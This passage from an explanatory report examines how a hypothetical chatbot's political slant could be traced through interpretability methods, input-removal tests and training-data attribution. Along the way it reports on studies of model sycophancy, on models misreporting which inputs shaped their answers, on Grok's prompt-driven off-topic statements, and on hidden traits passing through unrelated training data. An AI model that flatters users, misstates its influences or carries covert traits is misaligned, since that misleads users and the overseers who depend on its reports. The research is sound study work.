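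*The Neutral Mask* applies this to partisanship. It trains an autoencoder on one layer's activations for 190,491 congressional tweets. The autoencoder turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, of which 64 can be active at once. The study compares each feature's direction with the partisan axis, and separately ranks features by how much weight a classifier gives them when it predicts the tweet author's party. The same procedure, applied to Tern's answers about ballot measures, might show that the lean score rises with features for official summaries, commuting and praise of public services.

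Sparse autoencoders are probably most useful for discovering unknown concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they are good at this and weaker at acting on known concepts. In one evaluation they review, with 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained on the model's own activations. In another, prompting a model to include a concept worked better than steering it with an autoencoder feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the method lower priority after these results. The matter isn't settled, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. For Tern, researchers could use an ordinary probe to measure slant and an autoencoder to suggest what the slant consists of.

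### Swapping activations between two prompts

To show what caused an answer, the researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose Tern's memory includes a remark that Maria takes the bus to work, and her lean score is 1.8. When the researchers change the remark to say that she drives, the score falls to 0.6. They then rerun the bus version, replacing its activations at one layer and one word with those from the driving version, and let the model finish the calculation. If the score is now 0.8, the swap has removed 1.0 of the 1.2 difference, or 83%. Repeating this for every layer and word produces a map of where the remark takes effect.

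The swap is an experiment, so it shows causation, but only for whatever differs between the two prompts. Both versions of Tern's answer have a lean of at least 0.6, and swapping between them cannot explain that shared 0.6.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, used the method to study sycophancy. They gave seven open models multiple-choice exam questions and added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was always wrong. On average the models chose the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time. To see where this happened, the researchers applied the model's final step to the activations at every layer, as though the calculation had stopped there. This gave each option x a raw score l(x), which they rescaled to run from 0 for the least favoured option to 1 for the most favoured:

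DS(x) = (l(x) − min l) / (max l − min l).

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers. The runs with and without the user's opinion separated between layers 16 and 19, and from about layer 19 the user's answer was ahead. When the prompt contained an opinion, a strong preference for the correct answer never formed, so "overridden" may be the wrong word.

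These layer-by-layer scores are correlational. To test causation, Wang and colleagues swapped activations between the runs. Putting activations from the run without an opinion into the run with an opinion cut sycophancy in Llama by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32, the last one. By that point the model has done almost all of its computation, so copying those activations comes close to copying the answer. The result confirms that the opinion changed the outcome, which the answers already showed, but it is little evidence of whether the change happened at layer 19. Swaps at each of the earlier layers would have been more informative. The paper also gives two different layers, 23 and 32, for the point where the runs differ most.

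The same study found that sycophancy changed by at most 4.4% in any model when users described themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts. In Llama's last layer, the activations for the three levels overlapped almost completely. Wang and colleagues conclude that models do not encode expertise. That seems too strong, because the last layer mainly has to determine the next letter of the answer, and the model could have represented expertise in earlier layers and then dropped it. Changing "they believe" to "I believe" had a larger effect, increasing agreement by 13.6% on average.

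So Tern might respond to Maria's remark about the bus even if nothing inside it amounts to a guess about her politics. Researchers who looked for such a guess and found none could not conclude that the remark had no effect.

### Steering along a direction

Another experiment adds a direction to the activations while the model is writing. If w is the slant direction from the probe, the researchers replace the activations h with

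h′ = h + αw,

where α sets the strength. A positive α should make Tern's answers more favourable to public spending, and a negative one less. If it does, the direction is able to cause slant. That doesn't prove it caused the slant in Maria's answer. Removing the direction is a better test of that. With u as w rescaled to length one, h′ = h − (h · u)u takes out whatever amount of the direction was present. If the lean score then fell from 1.8 to 0.4, most of the slant in this answer depended on it.

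In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used steering to test whether a model does the same thing internally when it agrees with a user sincerely as when it agrees to please. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly when nobody expressed a view. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model repeats it, the agreement is sycophantic, whereas if the user claims it is 6, the agreement is genuine. The model repeats the user's number in both cases, so a reader would need to know the correct answer to tell from the reply which kind of agreement it is.

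Qwen3-30B represented sycophantic and genuine agreement almost identically in its early layers but separately in later ones. The cosine similarity between their directions, which is 1 when directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to 0.07 by layer 25. Praise for the user had its own direction throughout. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model accept more wrong claims but barely changed genuine agreement or praise, each of which could also be steered independently. A developer who trained Tern to stop flattering people could therefore leave its tendency to agree with them intact.

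*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports a less clear-cut result in Llama-3-8B. Buchan built one steering direction from the difference between all disagreeing and all agreeing responses, then tested it on both sides of each topic. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is just agreeing with the user. On topics like this, steering reduced agreement by 89% from a starting level of 93%. It also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% from a starting level of 96%.

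Buchan found that the direction overlaps almost equally with sycophantic and factual agreement, with a ratio between 0.90 and 0.97, so the difference can't be explained by the direction lying closer to sycophantic agreement. Nothing else he measured in the activations before the reply began explained it either. He suspects that the difference arises while the model generates the reply, or in individual components whose signals are lost when researchers look only at their sum. The two studies are compatible, since Vennemeyer and colleagues built a separate direction for each kind of agreement, while Buchan deliberately tested the standard approach of using one direction for both.

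His test would suit Tern well. If removing the slant direction makes Tern less likely to write "modest", the researchers should also check whether its answers still include the fact that the measure would fund 40 bus routes, if that is true. If the fact disappears too, the direction may affect anything good Tern writes about the measure, not just slant.

Testing both sides also works for political questions that have no right answer, such as whether a tax rise is modest. Most sycophancy experiments rely on questions that do have one, but researchers can still ask Tern about the tax rise as a supporter and as an opponent, and see whether it agrees with both.

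The findings also depend on the prompt. Buchan's model was sycophantic only when he told it to act as a friend having a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the same topics fell from 93% to 5%, and steering then reduced agreement with correct statements by more, from 100% to 70%. A study of Tern's internals that left out the system prompt used with voters could find a different cause for the slant, or no slant at all.

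Steering can also fail. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews earlier experiments in which steering worked on average but had no effect on some inputs and shifted others in the wrong direction. In Braun's own tests of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions, steering worked more reliably when the example pairs all differed in a similar direction, which researchers can check before they steer. Buchan's method barely worked on a second model, Mistral-7B, reducing sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%. A failed attempt to steer Tern would therefore be weak evidence that it has no internal lean.

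### Tracing a route through the model

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to identify the whole path from words in the prompt to words in the answer. Much of that path runs through attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *The Culture Within*, though it concerns manners, not politics. They asked models for advice about social situations in 75 countries and sometimes included a false statement about local customs. For instance, they might state that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately, when the usual custom is to wait. Models that had given suitable advice when given only the country's name often followed the false statement.

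The researchers first trained a probe on the activations just before the answer began. The probe predicted whether a model would resist the false statement with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.92, depending on the model. A classifier given only the words of the prompt scored 0.14 to 0.23 lower, so the probe picked up information about how the model had processed those words.

They then tested whether the false statement caused the model's answers by blocking the model from using it while writing. With the statement present, 18.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 14.2% of Gemma-3-12B's matched the real custom. The table shows how much these shares rose when they blocked the statement in different places.

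| Where the researchers blocked the false statement | Llama-3.1-8B (points) | Gemma-3-12B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | +40.0 | +52.3 |
| Only layers 12–15 (Llama) or 18–23 (Gemma) | +29.0 | about +45 |
| Only eight attention heads within those layers | +28.5 | +9.2 |

Blocking the statement in every layer brought both models to nearly the same level as when the prompt did not contain it. Blocking it in a later group of layers did not help, nor did blocking other parts of the prompt. The statement therefore takes effect in a few middle layers, and in Llama almost entirely through eight of 128 heads. Erasing the statement's activations layer by layer showed that true statements enter at the same depth as false ones. Arif and colleagues infer that the models do little to check statements in a prompt against what they have learned.

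If Tern had read the Yes campaign's page before answering Maria, researchers could block the page's sentences one at a time to see which ones the word "modest" depends on. If the answer still leaned the same way with the whole page blocked, either the page didn't contribute to the lean or something else was enough to produce it without the page.

### How far to trust a feature

Suppose the researchers' autoencoder finds a feature for praise of public services that is strongly active whenever Tern's answers lean towards Yes. That feature may not be what causes the lean. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well such correlations predict the effect of changing a feature. They used four open models and tasks such as factual recall and simple arithmetic.

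For each feature they computed what the correlation implied about the effect of a change, and compared it with the effect calculated from the model itself. The second figure is

effect ≈ average of Δ · ∇F,

where Δ is the change to the activations and ∇F, the gradient, is how steeply the output responds to small changes in each of them. Gradients predicted the results of small steering experiments very closely. In the typical case, the effect was only 2.8% to 4.6% of what the correlation implied. A feature that seemed able to move the lean score by 1 would really move it by about 0.03 to 0.05.

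For example, suppose a feature for buses and a feature for praising public services are always active together in the texts researchers collect, but the later layers use only the second. The bus feature would predict the slant perfectly, but turning it off would change nothing. Correlation can also miss real effects. In three of the four models, about a third of the selected features had a real effect although the correlation implied almost none, mostly because these features were active on earlier words and the probe used only the last word. A feature that is active when Tern processes "bus" in the question could influence "modest" much later.

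When Guo and colleagues switched features off one at a time, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the correlation. The comparison is slightly unfair to the correlation because it counts a prediction of no change as wrong. Gradients also became inaccurate for most features when Guo and colleagues raised a feature to five times its highest observed level. For Tern, correlations can produce a list of candidate features, but the researchers should use gradients to choose among them and then check by switching features off.

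A second team might not find the same feature at all. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of activation data and compared their features with those of a reference version trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). In one setup on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data still rebuilt the activations nearly as well, so good reconstruction doesn't show that individual features are reliable. They also cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features.

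This is less damaging than it sounds, because other studies they cite found that the features of different autoencoders cover similar regions of the activation space, even when they divide it up differently, and that the unstable features carry little information. A claim that Tern's slant depends on a certain region is therefore safer than a claim that it depends on feature 12,044. An expert witness who relies on a single feature should expect the other side to train another autoencoder and fail to find that feature.

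One feature can also make up for the removal of another. Suppose removing either the public-services feature or the official-summary feature alone leaves the lean score at 1.8, but removing both lowers it to 0.6. As with Tern and the leaflet, removing one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither affects the score.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how common such interactions are. For each prompt, they removed the 16 most active features in many different combinations and tried to predict the results by adding up the individual effects. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the predicted ranking correlated with the true one at 0.978 on average, where 1 is perfect. When they combined features to steer a model on hard exam questions, the correlation was only 0.587, rising to 0.779 when they included interactions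 between pairs. Adding up effects may therefore be adequate for explaining an answer Tern has already given, but much less so for predicting what a combination of changes would do.

### Work on commercial models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models whose weights anyone can download. The largest model in the sycophancy and feature studies has 70 billion weights, and most have fewer than ten billion. Some results carry over between models, such as the separation of sycophantic and genuine agreement, which Vennemeyer and colleagues found in models from 4 billion to 70 billion weights. But the eight heads that explained most of the effect in Llama explained little of it in Gemma. A finding about Llama is a reasonable place to start with a commercial chatbot, but researchers would have to repeat the experiments on the chatbot's own model.

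Anthropic has done such work on its own models. *J-Space* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the company traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku for hidden multi-step reasoning and for planning ahead in poems. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and others, which looks for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does.

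The tool for this is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how each activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). The researchers argue that the representations it picks out work somewhat like conscious thoughts, which people can report and reason with, while most processing stays automatic. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, places these representations in a band of intermediate layers. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress.

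The lens could be useful for studying Tern whether or not this resembles consciousness. It might reveal that Tern was ready to say "public transport is good" while writing about Measure 12, even though the phrase never appeared in its answer. Its advantage over an ordinary probe is that it starts from effects on the output rather than correlations. But because the lens averages over many contexts, it describes what an activation usually leads to. To explain "modest" in Maria's conversation, the researchers would still have to change the activation there and measure the effect on the word's probability.

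### What success would prove

Suppose the researchers find a direction for approval of public spending, and removing it from Tern's activations in Maria's conversation cuts the lean score from 1.8 to 0.3, while removing a random direction of the same size has no effect. Suppose also that Tern still states the number of bus routes and the cost of the tax correctly, raters find several hundred regenerated answers close to neutral, and a second team gets the same result with its own examples. It would then be fair to say that Tern wrote "modest" because of an internal lean towards public spending.

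That would establish the link from internal state to answer, for this model and questions like Maria's. It would not show how the lean arose from Tern's training data and its developer's choices. It would also provide no evidence about what persuaded Maria. She may have skipped that sentence, or she may have been persuaded by the 40 bus routes, which would have been in the answer anyway.

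## Tracing an answer to its instructions, retrieved pages and training data

If Tern has an internal lean towards public spending, it could come from an instruction Tern received that day, a page it had just retrieved, or training text its developer collected years earlier. Investigators can test an instruction in seconds by deleting it and asking again. To test a document from the original training data properly, they would have to retrain the model from scratch without it. It makes sense to start with whatever is easiest to remove.

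| Suspected source | How to take it away | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Delete a line and ask again | Seconds per answer |
| Retrieved pages | Leave out one page and keep the rest | Seconds per answer, for each page |
| Chat memory | Delete a remark, or switch memory off | Seconds per answer |
| Later training | Repeat a round of training without the suspect examples | Often hours or days of computing |
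| Original training data | Train a new model without the suspect documents | About as much as the first model |

If the answer still leans with an empty system prompt, no retrieved pages and no memory, training is enough to produce the lean, though the inputs may have added to it. A developer that saved copies of the model between rounds of training can compare them to narrow down which round introduced the lean, without retraining anything. Suppose the lean score for "modest" over "steep" is 0.1 before the round in which raters scored answers and 1.5 after it. That round introduced most of the lean, although the comparison doesn't show which of its examples were responsible.

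### Removing one input at a time

In a removal test, investigators keep the question fixed, remove one input and see whether the answer changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) defines the test precisely for questions with short answers. An input is influential if the model gives the answer that input points to, but does so at most once in four reruns without it. If the model still gives that answer in three or four reruns, the input is non-influential. If it does so in two, the result is inconclusive.

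Four reruns are too few for a single case like Maria's. If Tern would write "modest" half the time without the Yes campaign's page, investigators using this test would judge the page influential 31% of the time and non-influential 31% of the time, and would reach no verdict the rest of the time. Errors like these matter less when researchers average over thousands of questions. For one conversation, investigators should rerun the answer several hundred times or read the word's probability directly from the model.

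They also have to decide what removing a web page means. Deleting its text from Tern's prompt shows what the page contributed to this answer. But if the campaign had never published the page, Tern's search would have put another in its place, perhaps one making the same claim. The campaign's responsibility depends on how the actual answer differs from the one Tern would have given in that case. Waiting for a source to disappear by itself, as Democracy Works disappeared from ChatGPT's citations after the election, is a poor substitute for removing it, because other things change at the same time.

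### Asking the model what it relied on

Models often misreport which inputs changed their answers, so asking Tern may not be reliable, though it would be much simpler. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven leading models to end each answer with a line naming what they had relied on, and checked that line against the removal test. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models listed it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini listed it in 71%, but it also listed 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on the two kinds of case, ranged from 0.50, the score for guessing, to 0.66.

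The researchers then trained four smaller open models to do better. They let each model answer, used the removal test to find what had influenced it, rewrote only the final line to match, and trained the model on the corrected answers. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning didn't have this effect. One such model scored 0.74 in its reasoning, which users don't see, but 0.50 in its final answer.

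The improvement barely extended to system prompts, where an investigator would look first. When Zhou and colleagues put the suggested answer in a system-prompt note, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. They had not included such notes in the training, so training on them might help. For now, a chatbot's statement about its hidden instructions is weak evidence of how those instructions affected its answer.

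### When two inputs support the same answer

The removal test classes an input as non-influential if the model would have given the same answer without it. This is a reasonable definition of dependence, but when two inputs support the same answer, the test can class both as non-influential because either one is enough to produce it, as happened with Tern and the leaflet. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with several inputs, but those inputs supported conflicting answers, so their results don't show how well models handle inputs that agree.

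In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) study a case of this kind, in which new evidence and pressure from a user favour the same conclusion. They separate the effects of the two with the same four-group design as the trial of Tern and the leaflet. Where the evidence or the pressure is absent, they replace it with a neutral text of similar form.

Suppose Tern has read an independent estimate that the tax would cost most households little, and Maria has written that she hopes the measure passes. The lean scores might be:

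| | No pressure from Maria | Pressure from Maria |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Estimate | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Removing either the evidence or the pressure from Maria's actual conversation lowers the score by only 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 1.6. Guo and Cui measure the effect of evidence by averaging its effect with and without pressure, which gives (0.1 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.8. The effect of pressure, calculated the same way, is also 0.8. These averages show that both inputs mattered, but not that either alone would have had nearly the full effect. An investigator should therefore publish all four scores.

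It matters which input led the model to write "modest", because an estimate of the cost is a good reason to use the word and Maria's hopes are not. But when Guo and Cui compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, the broad differences they measured between the models could change with the neutral text, the randomness setting or the format of the reply. The number of combinations also doubles with each added input, so testing ten inputs fully would take 1,024 versions of the prompt.

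### Grok and South Africa

The system prompt, usually the easiest source to check, seems to explain Grok's behaviour in May 2025. On 14 May, Grok's account on X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the system prompt early that morning had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to review changes more strictly.

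The decisive evidence was xAI's own record of what had changed, which outsiders could not inspect, but the behaviour they could see also suggests an edited system prompt. If the cause had been a bias in the weights or a slanted web page, the statements should have appeared mainly when people asked about South Africa. An instruction in the system prompt can affect replies on any subject because it is present for all of them. The behaviour also began abruptly and ended within about a day, which fits an edited instruction much better than a retrained model.

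Some of Grok's replies to users attributed these statements to instructions from its creators. The company later gave a similar account, but the replies were weak evidence because models' reports of how system prompts influence them are so unreliable.

This evidence does not establish why Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll. The timing is consistent with the prompt change, but the statement came up in a discussion of the Holocaust, so it is weaker evidence of the prompt's influence than the off-topic replies. Separating the prompt from other causes would require rerunning that week's model with and without the changed line.

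xAI described a test of this kind two months later, after Grok had praised Hitler. The company said that it had experimented with removing parts of the bot's instructions to find the lines responsible. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. This is a removal test on a commercial chatbot, and it identified lines that nobody had necessarily written to produce that result.

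### Russian propaganda and missing coverage

A dispute about Russian propaganda centres on retrieved pages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that about a third of the time, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network. The network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes millions of articles a year but attracts few human readers. NewsGuard and others concluded that the network was planting material for chatbots to pick up, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

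Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). In their audit of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, mostly with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. They argue that chatbots cite these sites when reliable outlets have published little on a subject, a gap researchers call a data void.

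Much of the gap between a third and 5% probably comes from differences in the questions asked. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts imitated a person trying to spread them. Its figure shows that chatbots can be made to repeat the claims, but not how often ordinary users would see them or whether the network's output caused the chatbots to repeat them.

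Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots referred to the network mainly on narrow questions with little other coverage. If the sheer volume of articles were enough, chatbots should cite the network on well-covered subjects too, so the finding favours their explanation for retrieved pages. However, this is one audit, and it provides little evidence about what the models absorbed in training.

The two explanations can also both be true of the same error. A lack of coverage can't supply a false claim by itself, and a planted page has little effect if ten better ones rank above it. If the chatbot repeats the claim only because coverage is lacking and a page was planted, either removing that page or adding a reliable one would prevent the error. Investigators could try both changes on the same question, but neither study reports that anyone has.

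### Estimating the influence of a training document

Training data is much harder to test, because deleting a document after training doesn't undo its effect on the weights. The direct test is to train the model again without it. An influence function estimates the result of that test without the retraining. For Tern's sentence and one training document, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Compute the sentence's loss, L(q), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A lower loss means a more likely sentence.
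2. Compute the gradient ∇L(q), a list that gives, for every weight in the model, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
3. Compute the same list for the training document, ∇L(z).
4. Estimate how far the weights would have moved without the document. This depends on H, the Hessian, which describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Where it curves steeply, the other documents hold the weights in place. Where it is nearly flat, losing one document can move them further.
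5. Multiply the sentence's sensitivity to each weight by the estimated movement of that weight, and add up the products.

In symbols,

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive score means that Tern would have been less likely to write the sentence without the document. To study the choice of "modest", investigators could subtract the document's score for the same sentence with "steep" instead. This removes most of the score a document would get just for being about fuel taxes.

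*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons to distrust the formula. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change of weights would lower the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The standard corrections for this change what the formula estimates. H also has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes it far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

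Even a perfect estimate could mislead, because it measures the influence of one document at a time. If ten thousand articles describe fuel taxes as modest, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the method would correctly assign each a tiny influence. An investigator who relied only on those estimates would miss the articles' combined effect.

### Documents that resemble an answer

Searching for matching text is much faster. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds stretches of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. It favours long and unusual stretches and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds. It can do this because the institute, which makes the OLMo models, publishes their training data. Commercial services don't publish theirs, which is partly why *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large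 Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) calls attribution "still largely unsolved".

OLMoTrace's developers warn that a match with a training document doesn't mean the document caused the output. If Tern's training data contained "a modest rise in the fuel tax", the phrase might come from a Yes leaflet, a newspaper quoting the leaflet or an opponent mocking it. The words are ordinary, so Tern might have produced the phrase even without training on any of these. The documents that made Tern's answers favor public spending may share no phrases with this answer.

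In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) measured how often a text's resemblance to an answer misleads a search for the answer's source. They trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and asked the models questions about the articles. The collection also contained decoys, which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but omitted or altered the fact that answered the question. The best of eleven ordinary search methods put a genuine source among its top ten results 37.3% of the time. A ranking model trained to reject decoys did so 52.2% of the time. For questions phrased indirectly, the figures were 12.0% and 17.7%.

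Finding a document that supports an answer does not show that the document caused it. Li and colleagues counted any faithful paraphrase of the right article as a success, although the model might have learned the fact from a different version. They acknowledge that a high rank is not definitive evidence of causation.

### Checking the estimates against retraining

To test whether influence functions identify the right documents, researchers need cases where they know which data mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues created such cases by training pairs of small models, one on all the data and the other on the same data without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then used only test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether the ten documents ranked most influential for each question came from the removed sentences.

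| What the model had learned | Best share of the top ten containing it |
|---|---|
| Sentences such as "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" matching the right person | 30% |
| Facts linking two names, in two separate models | 35% and 26% |

Many of the other documents were more loosely relevant. For the facts, 66% of the top ten sentences found by one influence method on the model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. The method also ranked fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." too highly, because an adjustment for length gave too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

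The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its data supported. After the researchers removed the sentences linking the names, and many that mentioned only one of them, a new model trained on the remaining text still got about 400 of the 660 right. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses or come from sentences the filter missed, but related facts can also help a model reach the same answer. Tern's lean might survive in the same way if its developer deleted every article praising fuel taxes.

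Repetition makes the sources of an answer harder to find, even in controlled experiments. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts and varied how many documents contained each one. As the number rose from 1 to 50, the share of true sources recovered by the attribution method TRAK fell from about 90% to below 10%. For EK-FAC, which approximates H differently, the share fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added documents that copied the form of the question but not its content, TRAK found almost none of the true sources.

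They attribute the failure to averaging. Often only a few words in a document carry the evidence, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their influence. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the word. Once the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1, so the words that state the fact contribute almost nothing to the calculation. Removing that factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring words raised one simple method from 1% to 100% in one test. Across six methods, the average gains ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

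Yu and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked documents from another dataset and retrained the model. At the largest number of removals, accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with the standard version of TRAK and by 40% with the corrected loss. These results are promising, but they all concern single-word answers to factual questions. No single word expresses a lean towards public spending, so it isn't clear that counting the top ten words would help.

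Different methods also give different results for the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-comparison models or shared words. It tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same family, and mostly stayed below 65% between families.

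The comparison doesn't show which family is right, since it involved no retraining. Schoenegger and Roth warn that an accuser acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim and ignore the others. Agreement between two gradient methods on the same leaflet is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they would tend to agree even if both were wrong.

Investigators should therefore name their method before they see its results, and retrain the model to check the documents the method finds. Retraining takes a lot of computing even for research models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time for its retraining checks. Influence estimates are a weak substitute, because they corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting the data in several studies that *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites.

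### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Text searches can also miss the responsible documents because these may have no apparent connection to the answer. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the filtered lists. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model.

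If an older model had a lean and Tern's developer used it to write training examples about arithmetic or gardening, Tern might pick up the lean in the same way. An investigator who searched those examples for opinions on public spending would find none.

Later work suggests that this is possible but far from certain. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect, but finds it stronger for some traits than others and nearly absent in one of the models tested. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences for animals can pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, though only two of five preferences did so strongly.

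*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect disappeared when researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect also depended heavily on the context being the same in training and testing. If this holds generally, investigators need to know how the developer ran Tern's later training before they take the possibility seriously. They may also have to trace back through more than one earlier model, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that traits which reached a first student faded only slowly as each model trained the next.

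A method based on the model's activations might catch data that a text search misses. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, built directions for traits such as sycophancy by subtracting average activations, as in the slant probe. To screen training data, they took each prompt and compared the answer in the data with the answer the model would have given by itself:

score = average of (h(answer in the data) − h(model's own answer)) · v,

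where h stands for the activations and v for the trait's direction. A high score predicts that training on the data will push the model towards the trait. In a large collection of real conversations, high-scoring examples strengthened the traits even after a language model had filtered out those that openly displayed them.

The comparison with the model's own answer matters because a cheerful answer about buses adds little if Tern would have been just as cheerful anyway. But the method can detect only traits that someone has thought to name, and a score is a prediction about a set of examples, not proof that they caused the lean. These results also don't show that the method would have caught the owl numbers, although *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites several studies that link such transmission to internal directions.

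Tern's developer could use a direction for approval of public spending to flag 5,000 examples from the later training. It could then repeat that training twice, once without the flagged examples and once without 5,000 chosen at random. If the lean score fell from 1.5 to 0.3 without the flagged examples but only to 1.4 without the random ones, and further runs gave similar results, the flagged examples would be responsible for most of the lean, whatever they appeared to be about.

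## Connecting model internals to effects on people

Suppose investigators have traced Tern's lean to 5,000 training examples and found the direction in its activations that makes it write "modest". Suppose also that a randomised trial shows that reading Tern's answers raises support for Measure 12. Together, these findings don't show that the lean raised support, because the voters may have responded to the bus routes instead. The lean explains the shift only if voters would have held different views after talking to a version of Tern without the lean.

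That is a claim about the difference between two interventions on the model:

effect of the lean = average over voters of [Bᵢ(Tᵢ(1)) − Bᵢ(Tᵢ(0))].

Here Tᵢ(1) is the conversation voter i would have with Tern as it is, and Tᵢ(0) is the conversation she would have if researchers had removed the direction. Bᵢ is her support for the measure, from 0 to 100, after a given conversation. Researchers can estimate the effect by randomly assigning half the voters to each version of Tern and comparing the two groups' average support.

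### Why multiplying two effects misleads

Combining results that investigators may already have would be cheaper. Suppose the direction raises the slant of Tern's answers by one point, on the scale from −3 (favours No) to +3 (favours Yes), and in a separate trial each point of slant raises readers' support by 2 points. Multiplying the two gives an effect of 2 points on support.

Multiplying the change in slant by the effect per point works only if every extra point of slant has the same effect. Suppose average support is 50 after a neutral answer, 52 after an answer rated +1, 53 after +2 and 51 after +3, because readers start to distrust an answer that sounds like a campaign leaflet. A trial comparing neutral answers with answers rated +1 would show a gain of 2 points of support per point of slant. If the direction moves Tern's answers from +1 to +3, multiplication predicts a gain of 4 points,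 but support would fall by 1.

Differences between people cause a separate error. Let aᵢ be how far the direction raises the slant of the answers voter i receives, and bᵢ how far each point of slant moves her. Even if every voter responds in a perfectly linear way, the true effect is

average of aᵢbᵢ = (average of aᵢ) × (average of bᵢ) + covariance of aᵢ and bᵢ.

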